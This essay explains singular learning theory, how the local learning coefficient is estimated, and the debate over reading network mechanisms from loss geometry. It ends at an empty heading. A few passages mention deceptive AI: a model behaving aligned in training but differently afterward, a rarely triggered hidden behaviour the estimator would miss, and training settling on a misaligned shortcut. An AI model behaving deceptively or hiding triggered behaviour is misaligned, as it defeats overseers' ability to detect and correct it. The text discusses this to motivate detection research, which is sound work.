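# Whether singular learning theory justifies reading a neural network's mechanisms from the local geometry of its loss

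## What the learning coefficient measures and how it is estimated

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings describe the same probability distribution. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed it from the late 1990s onward using algebraic geometry. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the required fit becomes closer. Since about 2023, researchers in developmental interpretability, which tries to understand a network's structure by studying how it forms during training, have estimated the learning coefficient of networks partway through training. They interpret changes in it as signs that the network has formed new internal structure.

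### Loss landscapes, degeneracy and mechanisms

A neural network computes a function that depends on its parameters, the d numbers that training adjusts, written together as w. The loss L(w) scores the network's predictions, and a lower loss means better predictions. In this theory, the loss is the average, over the data, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all d parameters. For neural networks, this landscape is not a set of separate valleys, each with a single lowest point.

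Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters near a given setting can vary without changing the loss. For example, if a network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v, its output is uvx, so doubling u and halving v leaves every output unchanged. If the loss is lowest when uv = 6, every point on that curve is a minimum. Larger networks have many more freedoms of this sort. When a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

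A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change in each parameter direction, has full rank everywhere. In a singular model, different parameters can give the same distribution, and the Fisher information can lose rank. Neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models are all singular. Most classical large-sample theory assumes a regular model.

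A mechanism is a computation carried out inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes mechanisms in terms of circuits, which are sets of connected components that jointly produce some behaviour. A standard example is induction. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model predicts C because two of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) together look up what followed the earlier A B. Researchers test such a claim by ablation, removing or replacing a component's output to see how the predictions change. A circuit is therefore a claim about components and the effects of interfering with them, whereas the learning coefficient is defined without reference to components, as a property of the loss near one point in parameter space.

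### Volume scaling

Choose a local minimum w* of the loss and a small ball around it in which no parameter setting does better. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and under the theory's conditions it always does so in the same form:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this local version; Watanabe's original coefficient uses the entire parameter space instead of a ball. In both, L is the loss over the true data distribution, which nobody observes directly, rather than the loss on a training sample.

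A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the remaining region takes λ more bits. At a minimum with λ = 10, each halving leaves about a thousandth of the volume.

Four small losses, each with its minimum at zero and each parameter running from −1 to 1, show most of what can happen.

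| Loss | Parameters | Size of the region with loss below ε | λ | Half the Hessian's rank at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (u+v)² | 2 | about 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 2 | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2, with m = 2 | 0 |

For the ordinary quadratic loss w², the region where the loss is below ε is an interval of length 2√ε, which gives λ = 1/2. Each of the d parameters in a regular model contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2. The loss w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 shortens its interval only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for w².

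The loss (u+v)² depends only on the sum of the two parameters. Its low-loss region is a strip along the line u = −v, and moving along the strip doesn't change the loss, so λ stays at 1/2 although there are two parameters. The loss u²v² is, up to a constant, the loss of the small network above when the correct output is always zero. It is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. The volume of the region around this cross shrinks with the same power of ε as the volume of a single strip, and the extra volume near the crossing adds only a logarithmic factor.

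The last column of the table concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its rank at a minimum, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves upward, bounds λ but does not always determine it. Half the rank equals λ for w² and (u+v)², but not for w⁴ or u²v², where the rank at zero is zero. The loss w⁴ still rises away from zero, but more slowly than any quadratic. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* proves that if the rank is r, λ is at least r/2 and at most r/2 + (d − r)/4. The upper bound contains a quarter because a direction without curvature at a minimum can have no cubic term either, so the loss along it grows no faster than a fourth power. In a large network with low Hessian rank, the range between these bounds is wide.

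For harder cases, mathematicians change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of even powers of the coordinates. Heisuke Hironaka proved that this is always possible for analytic functions. If a coordinate appears in the loss with power 2k, and the change of variables multiplies volume by that coordinate raised to the power h, then the coordinate has the ratio (h+1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) works through (ab+c)² + a²b⁴, the loss of a small neural network with three parameters. Its coefficient is 3/4, while a regular model with three parameters would have 3/2.

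Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates does not change λ. Older measures of how flat a minimum is, such as the determinant of the Hessian, change when one rescales a network's weights without altering its function.

### Free energy

The volume exponent is relevant to learning through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density φ(w) over parameter settings and weights every setting by how well it predicts the n training examples. The resulting posterior is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on those examples. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the integral of this product over the region. A region with lower free energy therefore has a larger share of the posterior.

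Watanabe's theorem gives the free energy for large n:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the training loss at the best parameters in the region. The fuller formula also subtracts (m−1) log log n and adds a random remainder that does not grow with n. The integral is roughly exp(−nL) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum, because the exponential gives almost no weight to settings with much higher loss. That volume is of order n^(−λ) by the definition of λ, so its negative logarithm gives the λ log n term. In a regular model λ = d/2, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to penalise models with more parameters.

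Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that the learning coefficient λ also describes prediction error. If the model can represent the true distribution, averaging its predictions over the posterior gives an expected excess loss of about λ/n on new data.

The formula assumes that learning is Bayesian and that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The parameters must lie in a closed, bounded set on which the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Networks built from smooth functions such as tanh can meet this condition, but the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, does not. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that non-analytic activations would need a separate theory. Another condition limits how much the difference in log-probability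 between the best parameters and nearby ones may vary from example to example. This condition holds automatically if some setting of the model reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe warns that it fails in general if no setting does and the model is singular, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the assumption is reasonable for real data. Finally, the theorem keeps the model fixed while n goes to infinity, and it does not quantify the remainder at any particular n.

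A made-up example shows how loss and degeneracy trade off. Suppose the landscape has two basins. Basin A has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, and basin B has loss 0.49 and λ = 20. B fits better, but A is more degenerate. A's free energy minus B's is 0.01n − 10 log n.

With 1,000 examples, A has a free energy of about 569 and B about 628, so the posterior odds are about e^59 to 1 for A, although A has the higher loss. The free energies are equal at about n = 9,100. With 20,000 examples, B's is lower by 101, and A has almost no posterior probability. The change is abrupt. Between about 8,600 and 9,640 examples, the odds go from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B. The terms that the formula leaves out can shift the crossing point. If they differed by 5 between the basins, it would move by about 560 examples.

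If the two losses had been equal, the posterior would have favored A at every sample size, by a factor of roughly 10^40 at n = 10,000. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference for the lower coefficient at equal loss internal model selection. Users of the theory want to apply this idea to networks, where two basins might hold different algorithms for the same task. In the example, the crossing from A to B happens as the number of examples grows, not the number of training steps. The example also doesn't describe a route from A to B, because the posterior is a distribution over parameters and involves no movement.

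### The estimator

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a network of realistic size. Random points in a ball with millions of dimensions almost never land in the low-loss region, and exact algebraic methods work only for small or special models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gave the first algorithm guaranteed to finish and find the coefficient for any polynomial in two variables.

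The guide *learning coefficient estimation the details* describes a practical method that doesn't require measuring volumes: construct a distribution in which the coefficient appears as a parameter, sample from it, and solve for the coefficient. Suppose we draw parameters near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss), where the excess loss is the loss minus its value at w*. The volume of parameters with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, while the exponential makes parameters with higher losses less likely. Together, these two effects give an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average by nβ gives the coefficient λ. For the loss w², the sampled distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average of w² equals that variance, so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct coefficient. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

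The estimator of Lau and colleagues applies this to a checkpoint w*, the network's parameters saved at one moment of training:

λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average of L_n over the sampled parameters − L_n(w*))

The hat marks the estimate, as distinct from the coefficient λ. The samples come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The estimator perturbs the parameters around the checkpoint, moving them further in directions where the loss rises less, and measures how much the loss rises. At a degenerate minimum, many of these movements raise the loss only slightly, so the estimate is low.

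The inverse temperature, nβ, multiplies the loss in the sampled distribution and so sets the smallest loss difference the estimate can detect. Lau and colleagues take β = 1/log n. With n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,090, and at a minimum with λ = 10 the sampled parameters have a loss about 0.009 above the checkpoint's. Features of the landscape that change the loss by much less than this have little effect on the estimate.

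Watanabe introduced the choice β = 1/log n to estimate the free energy without knowing the true distribution. The training loss is a noisy estimate of the true loss, and the noise matters most near the minimum, where the true loss hardly varies. A smaller β spreads the samples further from the minimum. Watanabe proved that at β = 1/log n the sampled average of nL_n agrees with the free energy up to and including the λ log n term. After division by log n, the remaining random error shrinks like 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by a factor of only 1.4.

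The localisation strength γ sets how strongly a Gaussian term pulls the sampler toward the checkpoint w*. Without this pull, the sampler could drift into another basin, and the average would no longer describe the neighbourhood of w*. Too strong a pull can make the estimate too low. For the loss w², the estimate is nβ/(2nβ + γ). With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1 this is 0.49975, close to the correct value of 1/2, but with γ = 2,000 it is 1/4, which is the coefficient of the more degenerate loss w⁴. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when the sampler misbehaves. They conjecture that the pull does not change the coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to later work.

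They draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch, moves downhill by an amount scaled with nβ, adds the pull back toward w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as a training step, so the method can be used on networks with many millions of parameters. The user starts at the checkpoint, waits until the sampled loss stops rising, and averages only the losses sampled after that. In the experience of Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples have not spread out by the time the run ends and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run diverge. Some later work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, uses a preconditioned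 variant that adapts the step size to each parameter; *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) is one example.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD has converged on such a landscape, and badly chosen settings can seriously distort the estimate. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network with the sampler calibrated to that network, and 157 ± 57 for the same network with settings carried over from another configuration.

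The best check on the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. A formula by Miki Aoyagi gives their true learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues randomly generated several hundred of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and created training data from each. The estimates closely followed the true values across this range, including when they were taken at a minimum found by stochastic gradient descent. This is good evidence that the sampling can work at scale. But deep linear networks are an easy test, because the loss is a polynomial and the data come from a network of the same family, so the theory's conditions hold by construction. Lau and colleagues also tested ResNet18, an image classifier, but it has no known true value to compare with, so they rely only on differences between estimates made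 under the same settings.

### The inferences in dispute

Between Watanabe's theorem and a statement about what a network has learned lie four inferences, and critics have questioned each of them.

One gap is between the theorem, which defines the coefficient as a limit as ε goes to zero, and the estimate, which a sampler makes at a finite temperature. This gap can be large even without sampling error. For u²v² on the square above, where λ is exactly 1/2, direct integration gives an ideal estimate of 0.39 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.44 at nβ = 1,000,000, because the effect of the logarithmic factor shrinks so slowly. A very shallow bowl can also mislead, because it looks flat at a high temperature even though its minimum isn't singular. A low λ̂ is therefore evidence that the loss changes little at a certain scale. It doesn't establish that there is a true singularity, though an interpretability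 researcher may not need one.

The definition also requires a local minimum, but developmental interpretability takes its estimates at mid-training checkpoints, where the loss is still falling. Levine points out that the coefficient is undefined even at a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes but the loss falls in some directions, because the volume of nearby settings with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to zero as ε does. The estimator still returns a number at such points, sometimes a negative one, so a separate argument is needed to show what that number measures.

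The theory describes Bayesian learning, but gradient descent follows one path through parameter space and never computes a posterior. Levine treats the connection between the two as an open problem. Lau and colleagues say that the coefficient's role in guiding learning has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, though they suspect that it extends further. There is some reason for caution, because even the variational methods that statisticians use to approximate a posterior change the coefficient of log n in singular models, according to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022). In favour of a connection, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* finds that an idealised form of SGLD is drawn toward more singular regions. One can use λ̂ to measure the geometry around a checkpoint without assuming that this geometry led training there,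 but using it to explain why the network moved from one solution to another depends on the theory extending to gradient descent.

For interpretability, the most important inference is from a change in the estimated coefficient to a change in mechanism. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* presents estimation of the coefficient as the first generation of methods for detecting and understanding phase transitions, the abrupt reorganisations that a network may go through in training. A jump in λ̂ might show that something changed, but understanding the change takes more evidence. To locate it in particular components, researchers have built refined versions of the coefficient, as well as a related measure called susceptibilities. Identifying the computation that those components perform and explaining why it appeared when it did each require further evidence. The worked cases show that different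 geometries can have the same coefficient, since λ is equal for w², (u+v)² and u²v². For transformers, Barez and colleagues report that changes in the estimated coefficient coincide with known developmental events, but that researchers have so far made these matches largely after training, and that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

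## The case for reading internal structure from geometry

The argument for inferring mechanisms from the learning coefficient starts with the training data. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed applying singular learning theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Jesse Hoogland directs Timaeus, a research organisation that turns the theory into tools. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues organised the programme around phase transitions. They expected enough of a network's computation to form in transitions to make transitions worth studying first, though they did not expect all of it to form that way.

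### From data to geometry to structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning on examples and training on human preferences, shape a model's behaviour through the choice of training data. The data affect behaviour through the internal structure that training produces, and two networks that perform equally well in training can differ in that structure. One may follow the intended rule while the other follows a shortcut that fails in use.

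*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) explains in steps how training data leads to a network's algorithm. The data and the architecture determine the loss landscape, since the loss is an average over the data. The landscape and the optimiser then determine the path of training, which ends at weights that implement a particular algorithm. Proponents call this chain the S4 correspondence because it links four kinds of structure, those of the data, the loss landscape's geometry, the network's development and the final algorithm. If each link preserves enough of the structure before it, one could learn about the algorithm by measuring the geometry.

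The connection between data and final structure has support from outside the programme. Hoogland observes that training the same architecture on different data gives very different models, and that different architectures often learn similar internal representations when trained on the same data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review many examples of this convergence in vision and language models, but report that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

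The effect of data on the course of training is easiest to see in a deep linear network. The training data contain several independent patterns relating inputs to outputs, each with a strength s. Levine solves the two-layer case exactly for small, suitably aligned initial weights. The learned strength a of each pattern follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ is a time constant. It rises to s along an S-shaped curve, sooner when s is larger. If the rises are far enough apart in time, the training loss falls in steps, one for each pattern. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this as a model for a wider claim that patterns which explain more of the data become more firmly embedded in a network. Small language models fit it roughly, learning pairs of adjacent words before longer phrases and induction.

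The remaining link runs from a network's computation to the geometry around its weights. Hoogland's example is a dead neuron, a hidden unit with a ReLU activation whose input is negative on all the data, so that it always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. If the neuron has ten incoming and ten outgoing weights, none of the twenty adds anything to λ while it is dead. Once the network uses the neuron, they can together add as much as 9.5. Each weight contributes up to 1/2, but the total is reduced by 1/2 because scaling up the incoming weights and scaling down the outgoing ones by the same factor still leaves the loss unchanged. λ should therefore rise when training brings the neuron into use, whatever the neuron computes.

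Larger structures should affect the geometry of the loss in a similar way. A language model's induction heads, for example, lower its loss only because text repeats itself. Disturbing them therefore raises the loss, and their weights count toward λ.

Hoogland uses the term structural Bayesianism for the general hypothesis that the geometry of the loss landscape reflects the algorithms a model has learned. The plan is to infer the algorithms from the geometry, which might be easier than working directly from weights or activations. In the most ambitious form of the idea, which is still a hope for the theory's future, learned programs would correspond to singularities, and the steps of writing a program would correspond to the transitions of training. Hoogland compares this to the Curry–Howard correspondence in logic, which matches every proof with a computer program.

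Hoogland also compares λ to the length of a program, the number of bits needed to specify what the network has learned. Murfet was more cautious about this comparison in an interview with the podcast host Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Where the loss is locally a sum of squares, λ is half the number of variables that have to stay fixed, which resembles program length. But Murfet and a student, Will Troiani, studied noisy versions of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and found that tolerance to errors also lowers λ. A longer program that still works when a step goes wrong can have a lower λ than a short, fragile one. So a rise in λ need not mean that a network has learned a longer algorithm.

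### Detection, location, identification and explanation

Published arguments for reading internal structure from geometry differ in how much they claim. Suppose the estimated local learning coefficient, λ̂, of a small language model rises from 40 to 55 between two checkpoints. One could conclude that the model's internal structure changed (detection), that a particular attention head changed (location), that this head began to perform induction (identification), or that induction appeared then because the geometry favoured it (explanation).

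The most common claim is that changes in local geometry can be used to detect changes in a network's internal structure. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, write that internal structure develops "in tandem with" changes in the local geometry. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said that changes in geometry seem to correlate with changes in the algorithm. Murfet reasons that λ̂ should shift when the local posterior shifts to a different kind of solution, because λ̂ is estimated from samples of that posterior. He calls a significant change in λ̂ "perhaps evidence" of such a shift. A correlation of this kind supports detection only if λ̂ also stays stable when the structure doesn't change.

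A single number for the whole network can hide most of what happens in it. Murfet points out that a large model learns many things at once, so one part may go through a transition while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents and the total loss keeps falling smoothly. He therefore expects most transitions to involve only some of the weights and some of the data. The refined LLC is meant for such cases. Researchers freeze every weight outside one component, treat that component as a smaller model and estimate its coefficient. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for the heads of a two-layer transformer and reported that the heads gradually differentiate and specialise. This is a claim about where structure develops, and a first step toward identifying what that structure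 is.

Other work goes further toward identifying mechanisms. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates susceptibilities, which describe how sampled averages for each component would respond to a slight shift in the data, for instance toward computer code or legal text. In a transformer with three million parameters, the pattern of responses separates induction heads from multigram heads, which store common word sequences. *Towards Spectroscopy* applies the method to individual tokens (word fragments) and finds 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters.

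Both methods sort components or tokens into groups. To identify a computation, someone still has to recognise what the members of a group have in common and test that idea by intervening in the network. Hoogland gave Filan the example of a circuit that matches nested brackets. Refined coefficients suggested that information was moving from one layer to the next, and the researchers then used ablations to verify that heads in the two layers worked together.

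An explanation has to draw on the theory of learning itself. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free-energy formula, which implies that a Bayesian learner keeps to a simpler solution until it has seen enough examples to favour a more accurate one. With the rise of 15 from the made-up case above and a loss lower by 0.01, the learner would switch at about 14,400 examples. If induction appeared around then, the trade-off between loss and degeneracy could explain the timing.

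Applying this to training requires assuming that gradient descent at step t behaves like the posterior for some n that grows with t. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, which matters to them for its safety implications. If the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut and the complex one is the intended behaviour, training could end while the shortcut is still favoured, even though the intended behaviour fits the data best.

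### Measuring without a known mechanism

The direct way to follow a mechanism through training is to work out first what it is. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 for a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, teaches their paper as a full reverse-engineering of how transformers learn the task. The network adds numbers using sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Once the researchers knew this, they could measure at each checkpoint how much the network's performance depended on those frequencies. Researchers call such a quantity a progress measure. They saw the mechanism forming well before the network suddenly began solving problems it had not trained on.

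A progress measure tracks a specific computation, which λ̂ cannot do, but someone must already understand the mechanism to define one. Estimating the LLC requires only a checkpoint, a loss and some data. Proponents value this because nobody may think to look for the structures that worry them most. A deceptive model, for instance, could behave like an aligned one throughout training and differently afterwards. The training loss can also be measured without knowing the mechanism, but the free-energy formula allows for stages in which λ falls while the loss stays level, and a loss curve would not show them.

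Hoogland adds that transitions may be easier to study than finished networks. If each transition has two possible outcomes, ten transitions can lead to 1,024 different final networks, but any one network goes through only ten transitions. Hoogland compares this to how biologists trace an embryo's cells through successive branchings.

Estimating λ without naming a behaviour still requires choosing data, and that choice limits what the estimate can detect. Suppose a structure matters for one token in a million, and breaking it raises the loss on that token by 1. The average loss then rises by 0.000001. With nβ at about 1,090, the value for 10,000 examples, the structure adds at most about 0.001 to λ̂. The estimate would miss a hidden behaviour with a trigger this rare. Researchers could compute a refined LLC on data where the trigger is common, but they would first have to suspect that the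 behaviour existed.

Murfet has described the early experiments as a way of validating the instrument rather than discovering unknown mechanisms. He and his colleagues studied networks whose development they could check by other methods, and tested whether λ̂ changed when it should. They had reason to start there, since Murfet told Filan that he had at first been extremely pessimistic about estimating the coefficient in large networks. He later hoped that it depends on a few robust features of the posterior, which even a crude sampler can pick up. Checking a new instrument against known cases is sensible, but it only shows that λ̂ responds to stages other methods already reveal. It leaves untested whether λ̂ can find stages those methods miss, which would be the main advantage of an unsupervised measure.

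### What the proponents concede

Proponents acknowledge the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that stochastic gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under the posterior. Murfet told Filan that the step from phases of the posterior to phases of training has no rigorous justification. Hoogland said much of the programme's work is finding out how far predictions from the Bayesian setting transfer to gradient descent. In the 2025 talk, Hoogland said the method is to model training as idealised Bayesian learning, derive predictions, and test them on real networks.

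This framing makes the problem empirical and allows the theory to hold for some transitions and fail for others. It could also protect the theory from refutation, because proponents can always blame a failed prediction on poor transfer. To avoid that, they need to say in advance where they expect the theory to hold. Murfet partly does so. He expects Bayesian predictions to be most useful when training could reach either of two similar solutions, one simpler and the other with a lower loss. When the solutions are far apart in parameter space, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, and the posterior may be of little use in predicting it.

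Murfet thinks the programme can proceed without a proof that gradient descent follows the posterior, because λ̂ measures the geometry around a checkpoint however training got there. If λ̂ keeps matching structures that researchers confirm by other means, he expects the question of a proof to seem "a little bit academic". His view is reasonable for detecting and locating structure, which require only a reliable association, but not for explaining it.

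Murfet also concedes that the absolute values of λ̂ are most likely wrong for language models, though he trusts changes in λ̂ more. He acknowledged in 2024 that it was still unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large models.

### How others state the claim in 2026

The detection claim, as Levine states it, is that the estimated coefficient jumps at discrete moments in training, as a new piece of internal structure forms. Levine adds that the evidence so far comes from relatively small networks and that validation is preliminary. The survey also mentions a 2026 Timaeus report that used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with more than a billion parameters. For safety, Levine thinks researchers must still determine whether a small λ favours mechanisms that are also interpretable and robust. Levine's view is not entirely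 independent, since the acknowledgements thank Hoogland for conversations.

Simon and colleagues place developmental interpretability among several approaches to a theory of deep learning, alongside statistical, information-theoretic and physics-based ones. They see it as sharing their goal, a predictive theory of how networks learn, but using different tools. They endorse that goal but not the inference from λ̂ to mechanism. They also expect less from such a theory than proponents of structural Bayesianism do. They argue that a mathematical theory of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about semantic meaning on its own, and will need to be combined with research that studies features and circuits directly.

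## The objection that measured degeneracy is not a singularity

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob considers the estimate λ̂ real and useful but denies that it approximates the learning coefficient λ in realistic networks. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), Vaintrob argues that singular learning theory (SLT) gives the wrong explanation for a sound measurement.

Vaintrob accepts much of the theory's practical side, including that the free energy of a low-loss region governs how well a Bayesian learner generalises, and that λ̂ measures the size of that region at a chosen sensitivity to loss. Vaintrob rejects the further claim that networks are singular in the limit of infinite data and that the singularity's coefficient controls generalisation. Vaintrob makes exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks, and for models with around 20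 parameters.

Vaintrob has used the estimator too. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (2023), written with Nina Panickssery, already noted that Watanabe's formula becomes exact only as the number of samples n goes to infinity, while Lau and colleagues measure at finite n. The dispute is about how large n must be before that difference stops mattering.

### A network that learns to output zero

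Vaintrob's test case is meant to favour the theory, because the network has an exact singularity that mathematicians have studied. It has one input x, 128 hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is always zero. There are 256 parameters.

Vaintrob takes the exact coefficient to be 64. If all the output weights a are zero, the network outputs zero whatever the input weights b are, so there is a flat 128-dimensional surface of perfect settings. The loss rises in the other 128 directions, and each contributes 1/2 to the coefficient. Vaintrob wrongly judged that the places where this surface meets other perfect settings would not lower the total, but the argument about finite data doesn't depend on that judgement.

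The argument splits the network's output into Hermite polynomials (x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on), which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. Scaling each polynomial to have an average square of 1 makes the squared-error loss the sum of the squared coefficients, so each polynomial is a mode that adds its own amount to the loss. Only odd modes occur here, because tanh is an odd function.

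The coefficients shrink quickly because tanh is so smooth. For an input weight of 1, the squared coefficient of mode k falls roughly like e^(−π√k), reaching about 10^(−7) by mode 25 and 10^(−14) by mode 100. The rate depends on the distance from the real line to the nearest point in the complex plane where tanh becomes infinite. Vaintrob computed the coefficients for random networks with input weights between −1 and 1, and they matched the predicted law.

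A mode that adds much less than 1/n to the loss barely changes a setting's weight in the posterior, so n samples hardly constrain that mode. With a million samples, only the ten odd modes up to about k = 19 matter. Each can add at most 1/2 to λ̂, so λ̂ cannot be much above 5. An estimate of 64 would need 128 odd modes, up to k = 255, and therefore nearly 10^22 samples. These figures ignore constant factors.

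The number of modes that matter grows as (log n)², since e^(−π√k) equals 1/n when k = (log n/π)². If the modes contributed independently, λ̂ would grow at the same rate. The volume term in the free energy, which is the integral of λ̂ over log n, would then grow as (log n)³, whereas in Watanabe's formula it grows as log n. Vaintrob sampled from the posterior at a range of temperatures and found that λ̂ did grow roughly as (log n)². Vaintrob estimates that λ̂ would level off at 64 only at a data size larger than the visible universe.

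### The exact coefficient is about 5.65

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, objected in a comment that the true coefficient is far below 64. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks*, gives the exact formula for this architecture. With H hidden units, and r the largest whole number not above √H,

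λ = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2)

For H = 128, r is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65.

The count that gives 64 is correct near a typical setting where all the output weights are zero. Close to the origin, a low loss is possible with a smaller exponent. Suppose every input weight is smaller than n^(−t) for some small t. Keeping 128 weights that small adds 128t to the exponent. But the high modes depend on high powers of the input weights, so they shrink much faster than the low ones, and most of them drop below the 1/n threshold. The total exponent is smallest at t ≈ 0.022, where the small input weights add about 2.83 and the 11 or so modes that still matter add another 2.83.

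With the correction, Vaintrob's limit on λ̂ passes 5.65 at about three million samples, again ignoring constants, so the example no longer shows that λ̂ cannot reach the true coefficient for this network. Vaintrob accepted the correction but replied that the basic problem remains, and for wider tanh networks it does. The coefficient grows like √H/2, and by the same mode count a network with 10,000 hidden units would need about 10^19 samples before λ̂ could reach it.

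Gerraty also questioned whether the amount of data required must grow with width. With a linear function in place of tanh, the output is x multiplied by the single number a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H, so only one mode exists and λ is 1/2 at any width. For networks with a softmax output, and for some with ReLU activations, Gerraty cites Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), where the coefficient is also independent of width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that some activations with sparse power series behave similarly. The need for astronomical amounts of data therefore depends on the activation and doesn't apply to all large networks. Vaintrob expects higher-dimensional inputs and deeper networks to fit the singular picture even less well, but gives only general reasons for this and no calculation.

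The coefficient 64 in Watanabe's paper applies when the input weights stay fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained. That model is regular, and its expected excess loss on new data is about 64/n, compared with 5.65/n when both layers are trained. Watanabe concludes that singularities matter even in wide networks. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the excess loss is about 500,000/n for fixed input weights and at most about 13,737/n for trained ones. These results assume that n is much larger than the width, and they leave out a remainder of unknown size, so they do not establish what happens at realistic n.

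The fixed-weight network also shows that much of Vaintrob's objection still holds. The network has no singularity and its exact coefficient is 64, but the mode count applies to it as well, so with a million samples its λ̂ would be no more than about 5. A researcher who saw only this estimate could easily attribute it to a singularity, even though it came from a long series of rapidly shrinking curvatures.

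| Step in the learning-zero argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The squared coefficient of mode k falls roughly like e^(−π√k) | Provable, and confirmed numerically |
| λ̂ is at most about half the number of modes that matter at n | Provable according to Vaintrob, who sketches the argument |
| λ̂ grows as (log n)² | Heuristic, since it assumes that the modes contribute independently |
| Sampling shows this growth | Measured, though Vaintrob warns that low-temperature sampling is unreliable |
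| The exact coefficient is 64 | Wrong for the trained network, whose coefficient is about 5.65 |
| λ̂ levels off only at astronomical n | Extrapolated from the measured curve to the wrong value |
| Realistic networks behave in the same way | Conjecture |

### Modular addition and low-rank matrices

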